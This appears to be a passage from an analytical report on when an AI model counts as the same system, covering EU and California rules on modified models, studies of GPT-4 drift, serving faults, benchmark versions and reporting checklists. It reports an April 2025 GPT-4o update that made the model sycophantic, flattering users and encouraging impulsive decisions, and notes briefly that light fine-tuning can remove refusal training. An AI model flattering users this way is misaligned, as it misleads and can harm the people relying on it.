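|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Same model | Company is not a provider | Company becomes a provider |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Same model | Company becomes a provider | Company becomes a provider |

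The same training could produce identical weights in every column of a row, yet the legal result depends on who did the training and what they knew. This makes sense as a way to allocate responsibility, though not as a theory of what a model is, because the original developer already has duties for the whole life cycle and an outside company has none until a rule assigns them. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it can be unclear who did the training, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

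The one-third indicator is a poor guide to risk. Harding and Sharadin noted that a little tuning, using far less than a third of the original computation, can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A company that released a model with its refusals removed might well change the model's systemic risk significantly, so it could meet the Commission's general test while falling far below the indicator. The guidelines say the one-third figure is only indicative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats it more like the rule, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass one third. The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present.

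A company that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

### California's wording

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The transparency report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

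This phrase describes the result as a version of an existing model, whereas under Recital 128 of the AI Act a substantially modified high-risk system is a new one. In both cases, a large enough change requires new work from the developer. For general-purpose models, the Commission never treats further training by the original developer as creating a new model, and the developer's continuing duties cover the change, but in California the developer's own changes can trigger a new report. The California phrase includes no number comparable to the Commission's one third, so developers have to judge for themselves when a change is substantial.

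California can require a new report without deciding whether a modified model is a new one. Evaluators could do the same, because whether a developer should test again after a change depends on how likely the results are to differ.

### Two systems on the market at once

Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same one. It leaves the question to EU laws on particular products, some of which come close to answering it. A company seeking approval for a medicine can skip certain trials if its product is "essentially similar" to one already authorised. The maker of a medical device can rely on clinical data from another device if it shows the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. These rules cover whole products, so they do not settle whether an AI component in one product is the same as a component in another.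 Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the airport scanners, have no product law that could supply a test.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, treat several AI systems as one for classification if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that a company cannot escape the rules by splitting up its product. This rule does not determine whether two systems are the same.

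Ferrario says the gap matters when authorities decide whether a fault in one system calls for action on another, when resellers offer one product under several names, and when public buyers compare bids. He proposes a three-stage test in which an auditor checks whether the intended purposes match, then whether the profiles match, and then whether the measured levels match at the date in question. If the systems fail any stage, compliance evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

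This works for comparing bids but not for deciding recalls or identifying resold products. If a fault in its model makes a parcel-sorting robot send boxes down the wrong track, another robot with the same purpose and profile may run a different model without the fault, and a product with a different purpose may contain the faulty model. To decide what to recall, an authority has to compare weights and software to find which products share the faulty part. Likewise, an investigator who wants to know whether two labels cover one resold product has to find out whether the software inside is the same. Ferrario's checklist has a field for version and configuration identifiers, but his conditions do not require these to match.

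The test also saves little work for an auditor who wants to reuse evidence, because its last stage requires current measurements from both systems. The medical device rule is more useful here because a manufacturer that shows two devices are similar in ways that affect patients can then use clinical data from one to evaluate the other.

### Unrelated models as one system

Ferrario's view implies that systems running different models can be identical, which many people will find absurd. In one of his examples, two parcel-sorting machines run different deep learning models and may also differ in accuracy, reliability and safety. Ferrario says they are identical as sorting robots if their overall levels are equal. He adds that the managers, who know how much the machines differ in design and maintenance costs, find this hard to accept.

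The conclusion also doesn't help rank models. Suppose two triage systems from unrelated companies have accuracies of 91 and 97 per cent, and their only contract requires at least 90. On Ferrario's simplest scale both have a level of 1, so they count as the same system. A hospital choosing between them wants to know about the six-point difference, and researchers comparing the underlying models want to know which is better, but the criterion discards this information.

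Ferrario can reply that identity is always relative to a kind, so the two machines are the same when considered as sorting robots but may differ as software. He also allows the techno-function to be more specific, so it could mention the type of model a system uses. That would separate the two machines, but only because the description of their purpose would then include how the model is built. If that description is detailed enough, the view becomes the weights view or the configuration view.

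A better reply is that Ferrario's criterion for systems at one time describes equivalence, as when one brand of painkiller works as well as another for a headache. The criterion is then sensible, and the purpose and profile specify what the systems are equivalent for. It no longer determines how many AI systems there are, but a buyer or regulator rarely needs to know that.

Even this reading is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because they have no single purpose. Ferrario concludes that ChatGPT may be for answering questions, automating workflows and providing comfort. Two chatbots could be equivalent for drafting letters but very different as sources of medical advice.

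### A small fall in accuracy

Ferrario's criteria require equal levels, so if the scale registered every change in accuracy, a system that lost a tenth of a point would count as a new system. He responds by dividing the scale into plateaus, as in his simplest example, so that small changes usually leave the level unchanged.

Plateaus create sharp cutoffs, however. With a boundary at 90 per cent, a fall from 99 to 91 changes nothing, while a fall from 90.1 to 89.9 ends the system's identity. This is defensible if the provider promised 90 per cent, since a promise has to have a limit somewhere. It is harder to defend when chance decides the result. If a system's true accuracy is 90.5 per cent and an auditor tests it on 1,000 patients, it will score below 90 more than a quarter of the time. Monthly tests would repeatedly lead auditors to conclude that it was no longer the same system, even if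 its true accuracy never changed. Ferrario says that a temporary dip may be tolerable and that a sustained or joint decline should prompt reassessment, so an auditor should wait for repeated results before acting.

He also proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one index, as Euro NCAP's star ratings do for car safety checks. This makes the level less sensitive to any single measure, but a gain in one can hide a loss in another. If the index is a simple average, a triage system that scores 95 for accuracy and 85 for fairness has the same level as one with the scores reversed, though older patients may fare much worse under the first. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the setting and says that providers must declare and justify them. Under the AI Act, a system has to meet each requirement separately, so an average could not replace the legal test.

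The criterion also treats a system as new when an improvement changes its level. If retraining raises the triage system's accuracy from 85 to 92 per cent, for example, its level rises from 0.5 to 1. Few hospitals would want to repeat a full assessment just because a system had improved. The Act's exemption for planned changes deals with improvements better, because it lets a provider agree on a range of acceptable updates in advance.

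### Decisions for which purpose is the right test

Purpose and requirements should determine whether a certificate still covers a system after a change. A certificate states that a system meets certain requirements for a certain use, so a change matters if it affects the use or whether the system meets the requirements. One more training step may affect neither, even though it produces a new model on Harding and Sharadin's view. A hospital that starts using an unchanged triage system to decide which patients to discharge needs a new assessment, because nobody assessed the system for that use.

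Public buyers also have good reason to judge bids this way, as long as they set the profile before they see the prices. Legislators can use any rule that sensibly allocates responsibility for a modified model, including one that depends on who did the training.

None of these decisions determines whether a benchmark score still applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a checkpoint tested in March and the version released in June are one model if both came from the same pre-training run. The developer can keep a single set of documentation for both, but the March score may not hold for the June version.

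## Does one name keep meaning one system?

Readers who see one name on a March checkpoint and a June release will probably quote the March score for both. Whether that score applies to the June release depends on what has changed. The developer may have trained the weights further, changed the serving software or the harness, or released a version other than the one it tested. It may also give one model two names.

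### Aliases and snapshots

*Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, summarises how three large providers document their model names. Google moves its "latest" aliases for Gemini to each new release. OpenAI offers dated snapshots so that developers can tie software to one version. Anthropic distinguishes pinned identifiers from older convenience aliases that point to dated releases. An evaluator who queries a "latest" alias in May and again in August may therefore test two models but record one name, a mistake that using a snapshot prevents.

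A snapshot fixes the model, but its output and the system around it can still vary. According to tairc, OpenAI describes repeatable output as a best effort, and Anthropic warns that identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. A provider can also change the hardware, the code that picks tokens and the classifiers around a snapshot, and Anthropic keeps changing the classifiers on Opus 5. In a consumer chat app, the provider may change the model itself without offering users a fixed version.

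### New weights under an old name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou presented the best-known early evidence of drift in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction and replied with only yes or no.

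In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from the same period, points out that such a test rewards a model for guessing "prime" and punishes it for guessing "composite". Chen and colleagues later reported results for 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 per cent of these numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7, an addition error). It got 499 of the composites and 12 of the primes right, so it would have scored 99.8 per cent on a test of composites alone and 2.4 per cent on a test of primes alone.

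The critique also argues that all four versions were guessing, with March GPT-4 almost always guessing "prime". The two teams used different composites, which could explain how March GPT-4 still scored 84 per cent on a balanced test. The critics used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 per cent of which have a factor below 30. A model that tried a few small divisors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do badly on the critics' numbers and very well on the random ones. The fall to 51.1 per cent is good evidence that GPT-4 had stopped working through such questions when asked, but weak evidence that it had lost an ability to recognise primes.

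The programming result depends even more on the scoring. Chen and colleagues submitted each model's answers to 50 easy problems to an automatic judge, which accepted 52 per cent of GPT-4's answers in March and 10 per cent in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped the judge from running it. When the researchers removed everything but the code, the March score stayed at 52 per cent and the June score rose to 70. The original scores would still have mattered to a programmer whose software ran the answers directly, because the formatting marks would have broken that software.

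In another task, GPT-4's performance improved instead, for a similar reason. The model searched Wikipedia through LangChain, a software framework, to answer questions that needed several facts. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 per cent in March to 37.8 per cent. In at least one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer, but LangChain could not read it because it was in the wrong format.

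Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27 per cent of opinion-survey questions in June than in March. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers changed between runs, as did 7.0 per cent of the June version's. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that the two snapshots behaved differently.

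It does not show what OpenAI had changed. The critique attributes the change to fine-tuning, which is inexpensive and frequent and can bring out or suppress an ability the model acquired in its initial training. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI employees wrote in July 2023 that most metrics had improved, but conceded that performance might get worse on some tasks.

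The two GPT-4 snapshots had different dates, but in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer app, the weights have changed while the name stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving new post-training, the tuning that follows the first large training run. The last, in April 2025, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. A new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably contributed.

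OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

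OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. An outsider who ran a mathematics benchmark before and after the update might have found no difference and concluded that GPT-4o was unchanged.

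### The same weights, served differently

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three faults in its serving infrastructure. The model names and weights had stayed the same.

Starting on 5 August, the first fault sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so a user sent to the wrong one usually stayed there. The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word.

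The third fault involved the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's software considers only the most probable tokens, which it finds with a calculation that runs across many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. That method could return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

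Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of the tasks run on them, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, and if 16 per cent do, it falls by 3.2. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about two points, so a single run could miss the fault even in the worst hour and would almost certainly miss it in any other.

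The repair did not restore exactly the old service. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and warned that the set of tokens near the cutoff might differ slightly, so a few users might need to adjust their settings. All these details come from Anthropic, the only party able to trace the faults. The company also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders cannot check directly.

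In a later case involving the harness, users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to its own products, including Claude Code. Requests that other software sent directly to the models were unaffected. The table shows what someone running Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings would have been using.

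| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Other change in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | None |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Bug that deleted earlier reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Same bug |
| 10 to 16 April | High | None |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Instruction to write less |
| From 20 April | High | None |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting to shorten long waits, and reversed the change when users objected. The bug came from an attempt to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks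 of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These changes alone gave the default product five different configurations in under seven weeks. A Claude Code score from late March therefore reflects a worse product than one from February, although both could accurately be reported as Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at default settings.

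### The version tested and the version released

A score can also come from a version that never goes on sale. In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, to evaluate a new model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a few example grids and applies it to a new one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 per cent of 100 held-back tasks with 6 samples per task and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The second run used about 172 times as much computation, and ARC Prize later estimated its cost at $4,560 a task, against $26 for the first.

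OpenAI released a model named o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium on the same kind of held-back tasks. The medium run returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60 per cent. At high effort the model returned 37 answers and got 82 per cent of them right. That was too few answers for a reliable score, and the tasks that finished first were probably the easier ones.

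OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different, and ARC Prize now calls the earlier one o3-preview. The released model could process images as well as text, had less computation available when answering, and had been further tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. Because the models differed in all these ways at once, the effect of each difference cannot be determined from the scores. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without the benchmark training.

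The score was labelled correctly in December, when o3 was the tested model's name. OpenAI then released a different model as o3, so anyone who now quotes 87.5 per cent for o3 credits the released model with a result it did not achieve. ARC Prize responded well by putting a correction at the top of its original post and renaming the tested model.

The name Llama 4 Maverick was misleading from the start because it covered two different models. Meta announced the open-weights model in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement did attribute the rating to an "experimental chat version", but the weights that people could download were different. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference.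 LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version and changed its policies. According to AI News, the downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Owners in general have an incentive to make such substitutions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that an owner could swap versions between a test and the commercial release, because the version that does best in an audit may not sell best. The owner also has reasons to keep version details secret, since those details might reveal something about the model's design.

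Arena, formerly LMArena, tightened its rules on testing before release. Under the version dated 30 April 2026, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must make the model public within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the provider's word unless someone checks. A checksum would verify open weights, and Arena could check closed models with the behavioural tests that auditors use on hosted endpoints.

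A written confirmation does not correct for choosing the best score from many tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few providers could test many private variants on the site, publish the best score and withdraw the others. It identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above their true rating. Even if the provider released exactly that variant, so that the name matched the tested model, the score would still be too high. If the variants differed in quality, the overestimate would be harder to calculate, because part of the winner's lead would be real.

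### Two checkpoints and ten runs each

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. One checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10. These results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is twice as good, or that one name covers two systems of quite different ability.

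Fisher's exact test measures how surprising the result would be if the checkpoints were equally good. The nine successes would then fall at random among the 20 runs, which can happen in 167,960 ways. In 62,120 of these, the split between the two checkpoints is at least as uneven as 3 and 6. The p-value is therefore 62,120/167,960, or 0.37, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. With 3 successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 for significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

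The runs do not show that the checkpoints are equally good either. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates ranges from about 12 points in the older checkpoint's favour to about 60 points in the newer one's. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, a tester would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Long cyber tests are expensive, so small samples are understandable, but a report should give the counts and name the checkpoint for each.

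### One model under two names

One model can also have two names. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. A reader could mistake scores reported under the two names for evidence about two models.

Such scores can diverge more when the safeguards intervene more often. If the safeguards divert or block only some of the tasks, the same weights do the rest under both names, so apart from chance the two scores can differ by no more than the share diverted or blocked. About 8 per cent of tasks were diverted for Fable 5 in the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap there could be at most about eight points. On a test made up of cyberattacks, safeguards might divert nearly every task, and the two scores could be completely different.

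### What the four views call the same system

The table gives each view's count of systems in these cases.

| Case | Weights | Whole configuration | Behaviour | Purpose and legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update | Two | Two | Two | One |
| Sonnet 4 on sound and faulty servers | One | Two | Two | One |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code before and after 4 March 2026 | One | Two | Probably two | One |
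| o3 as tested and as released | Two | Two | Two | Unclear |
| Maverick on LMArena and as downloaded | Probably two | Two | Two | Probably one |
| The two Mythos Preview checkpoints | Two | Two | Undecided | One |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One | Two | Two | Two |

The European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one pre-training run as one model, which covers updates to GPT-4o and would cover a customised Maverick. Under this rule, the o3 preview and release are one model if they share a pre-training run, but OpenAI's list of differences doesn't settle whether they do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would also be one model under the Commission's rule, but Ferrario's view counts them as two because different safeguards mean different commitments to users.

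Where users complained that a system had declined, the purpose view often counts it as the same system before and after the change, which fits their complaint. People who said that GPT-4o had started flattering users meant that the product they relied on had changed for the worse, and they wanted it back as it had been. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Few users would have cared whether the restored GPT-4o was the same system as before, though Ferrario's formula and his commentary would give different answers, as they do for the repaired fitness app.

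Under the configuration view, every row contains two systems, so anyone who follows it will never apply one system's score to another that performs differently. The view usefully separates Sonnet 4 on a faulty server from Sonnet 4 on a working one, but it would also separate Sonnet 4 on two working servers that use different versions of the same compiler.

The weights view helps most with the third row. If Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code in March but its weights had not changed, an engineer should look for the cause in the harness, and a researcher can keep using scores from direct requests to the model. For the second row, the weights view is misleading on its own, because a customer who gets a Thai word in the middle of an English answer has a problem even if the weights are intact.

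### Settling a dispute

If a customer says that a model has changed and the provider says that it has not, they may be using different views of what counts as the same model. The provider may mean that the weights are the same, while the customer means that the answers are worse. Anthropic's two accounts show that both can be right. The evidence needed to settle the question depends on which meaning they agree to use.

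A developer can check that the weights are the same by comparing the checksum of the file it serves with that of the file it tested. An outsider needs either a copy of the weights or attestation from the hardware. For configurations, the best evidence is a dated log of changes to the prompt, default settings, harness and serving code. The Claude Code table above was possible only because Anthropic published the dates. For purpose, the parties need written commitments from before the change, since a provider can otherwise decide afterwards that the lost feature was never part of the product.

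To compare the behaviour of two versions, someone has to run both on the same tasks with the same scoring, often enough to measure how much the answers vary between reruns. Tairc gives the example of a summariser that leaves out an important caveat in one run out of a hundred. If it does so in 40 runs out of a hundred after an update, something has changed, but one run before and one after could not show that difference. The newsletter recommends a fixed set of questions to detect changes in known behaviour, and a changing set to find new kinds of failure. The scoring needs as much care as the model, because a new judge or a patched script can change a score even when the system hasn't changed.

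This evidence would resolve some of the disputes above more easily than others. LMArena settled the Maverick dispute within days by testing the downloadable version. More runs would settle the question about the Mythos Preview checkpoints. For o3, it would be informative to run the released model with 1,024 samples per task and the preview without the benchmark training, but only OpenAI could make either run possible. The GPT-4 argument moved quickly because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses, so the critics could inspect the answers and add the composite numbers.

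Once a provider withdraws a snapshot of a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test of it. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that OpenAI made it hard to do reproducible research or build reliable products by keeping its snapshots for only a few months. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weights model can run it again, though they may also need to have kept the harness and libraries used with it.

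Withdrawals affect leaderboards too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that removing models contributes to unreliable rankings on Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena. Ratings there come from votes between pairs of models. Newer models can't be paired with a withdrawn one, so their ratings can be compared with its rating only through opponents that were paired with both. Comparisons between old and new ratings become less meaningful as fewer such opponents remain.

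Before a model is retired, an evaluator can save its raw answers along with the prompts and settings. If the archive holds several answers to each prompt, an auditor can later compare them with a successor's answers, using a statistical test like that of Gao and colleagues, to find out whether the successor behaves differently on those prompts. The archive can't show how the retired model would have done with a better prompt or in a different harness. To find that out, an evaluator has to test the model before it is withdrawn or persuade the developer to run the old weights again.

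## Which attributes must be reported, and is reporting enough?

An archive of saved answers is useful to other researchers only if the published report identifies the system that produced them. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to report the system's fixed attributes as well as the operational context of a test, such as its settings and tools. The fixed attributes are the name, the version, whether the source is open or closed, and whether the model is a foundation model (trained broadly so that others could adapt it) or a fine-tuned one.

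They would also like evaluators to report the architecture and parameters, which come closest to defining a model's identity, but outsiders often can't obtain this information. The other fixed attributes substitute for it, some much better than others.

### What each fixed attribute settles

A name alone, such as "ChatGPT", may not identify the model that a paper tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields, to find the strongest model each paper had tested. It classified that model as GPT-3.5 or older in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, but only 207 of those papers use the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest give only "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

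Some of those teams probably tested a newer model. When Gringras and Salahshoor inferred the model from the date instead, the median distance between a paper's model and the best model of its time fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

A version number that identifies a snapshot narrows the model name down to one set of weights. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a 2023 score for GPT-4 belongs to the March snapshot or the June one, which behaved very differently. But even dated versions can mislead. One measure in the audit compares each tested model with a stronger model of the same family released within 90 days. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers that qualified, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose snapshots carry dates 90 days apart. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as one day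 earlier, which puts the pair outside the window. Using OpenAI's date cuts the median gap between paired models across all 4,014 papers from 12.63 to 8.54 points.

Date formats can also cause confusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates its criterion on versions with an example answer about an invented system, Apex 2.7. The answer dates two tested versions 1/11/2024 and 15/12/2024, and the public release 1/20/2025. The second date must have the day first and the third must have the month first, so the first could mean 11 January or 1 November. The context suggests November, but putting the year first (2024-11-01) would avoid the ambiguity.

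Anyone can check a model's name and version only if its weights are open. A team that downloads gpt-oss-120b can print the file's checksum in its report, and readers can compare it with the checksum of their own copy. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character checksum that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. Gringras and Salahshoor use this method to identify the prompts in their audit.

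A hash covers only the file it was computed from. The tokenizer and the template that formats a conversation are often in separate files, which need their own hashes. Some software also rounds the weights after loading them, and the hash doesn't show this change. A team that used a hosting company never had the file, so it has nothing to hash. A report that describes a model as "open weights" should therefore also say how the team accessed it. Otherwise, readers may assume that the team ran the published file when it queried somebody else's 4-bit copy.

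Evaluators of closed-weight models can only report the identifier that the provider gives them. If the provider changes the weights but keeps the identifier, two careful reports can use the same identifier for different models. Developers also seem to be disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they publish, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

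The last attribute, foundation or fine-tuned, is meant to show whether someone trained the model further after its general training. Almost every commercial model has had such training from its own developer, so the label helps only if it also states who did the tuning and why. Otherwise, readers may credit a released model with the score of a specially tuned copy. They can't correct for this by assuming that tuning always raises scores or always lowers them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that models with safeguards sometimes outscore versions without them, perhaps because the training that stops a model refusing requests also damages its other abilities.

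*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers who use a model to grade answers to name the grader's "base model", and gives GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as examples. The term could mislead readers because it usually means a model that has not been trained to follow instructions, and both examples are finished products that have been. A report can avoid the confusion by naming the grader's exact version and describing any further training it received.

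### Three lists compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for developers who publish their own tests of chemical and biological risk. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for researchers who test an existing model on a practical task. The table compares both checklists with the framework of Carro and colleagues.

| Attribute | Carro and colleagues | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | VERSIO-AI |
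|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Yes | Exact version of each model tested | Exact identifier that the provider exposes |
| Match with the released version | Not listed | Yes, with an estimate of any difference | Not listed |
| Open or closed | Yes | Not listed | Provider and access method only |
| Foundation or fine-tuned | Yes | Only as part of the safeguards | Not listed |
| Date of the test | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
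| Reasoning mode and effort | Not named | General item on elicitation | One item for each |
| Tools and harness | Yes | General item on elicitation | One item for each |
| Prompts | Full prompts | General item on elicitation | Prompting strategy |
| Safeguards in force | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Variation between runs | Yes | Number of runs and uncertainty | Number of runs per question |

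Most of the differences arise because the intended users differ. A developer can test a model with its safeguards on or off and knows which version it will release, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers both points. An academic testing a commercial product has no such choice, and the product may change the next month, so the test date is essential. None of the items in the table requires a file hash, although it is the only one of these details that would let outsiders confirm which open weights a team used.

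Gringras and Salahshoor argue that existing guidelines leave out the kind of study they have in mind. TRIPOD-LLM, for instance, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items but deals with clinical prediction models. However, two other guidelines make this gap smaller. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for medical studies, already covers the model's version, the query dates and the exact prompt, and a software engineering guideline by Baltes and colleagues covers versions, configurations, prompts and logs. VERSIO-AI does bring these details together for every field, and it singles out reasoning mode, which hardly mattered before late 2024. Its creators would be content for other guidelines to absorb it.

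A long checklist can hide the importance of the model's identity. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing, and 20 of them apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. If an assessor adds up the points, a report on such a test could earn 19 out of 20 without identifying the model, even though readers wouldn't know which model the other 19 answers described. An assessor should therefore treat the version criterion as a condition for scoring the rest.

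In VERSIO-AI, Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items: the exact version, the reasoning mode (where the model has one) and the "capability frame". The frame is the kind of claim a paper makes, whether about the best AI available, models in practical use or one tier of a family. A paper on gpt-5.4-mini would fail if it claimed to describe the best AI available. They estimate that reporting all three items would take about 500 characters in a methods section.

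However, the separate specification for VERSIO-AI makes the version and the date the grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date belongs among the core items. Their examples of exact identifiers, such as claude-opus-4-7, contain no date. If a provider can point such a name at new weights, readers need the test date to work out which weights were tested. Editors can judge the capability frame by comparing the abstract with the methods section, but they can't recover a missing date.

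### How much researchers report

Gringras and Salahshoor found papers for their audit by searching OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". The search returned 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. They could obtain machine-readable full text for about a quarter of these, and used a second prompt to search it for the date of the test. They did not accept substitutes such as the submission date or the model's release date.

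Only 877 of 4,757 full texts (18.4 per cent) gave the date of the test. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2 per cent) disclosed whether it was on. Ko and colleagues, whose results Gringras and Salahshoor summarise, had earlier checked 159 medical papers from leading journals against MI-CLEAR-LLM. The table compares the two audits, though they define the details differently, apart from the date.

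| Detail in the full text | Leading medical journals, 2022–2024 | *Frontier Lag* papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | Not reported |
| Date of the test | 50.9% | 18.4% |
| Prompts | 49.1% (exact prompt) | 71.9% (prompting strategy) |
| Web access or tools | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Randomness of the answers | 15.1% | Not reported |
| Reasoning mode | Not reported | 21.2% |

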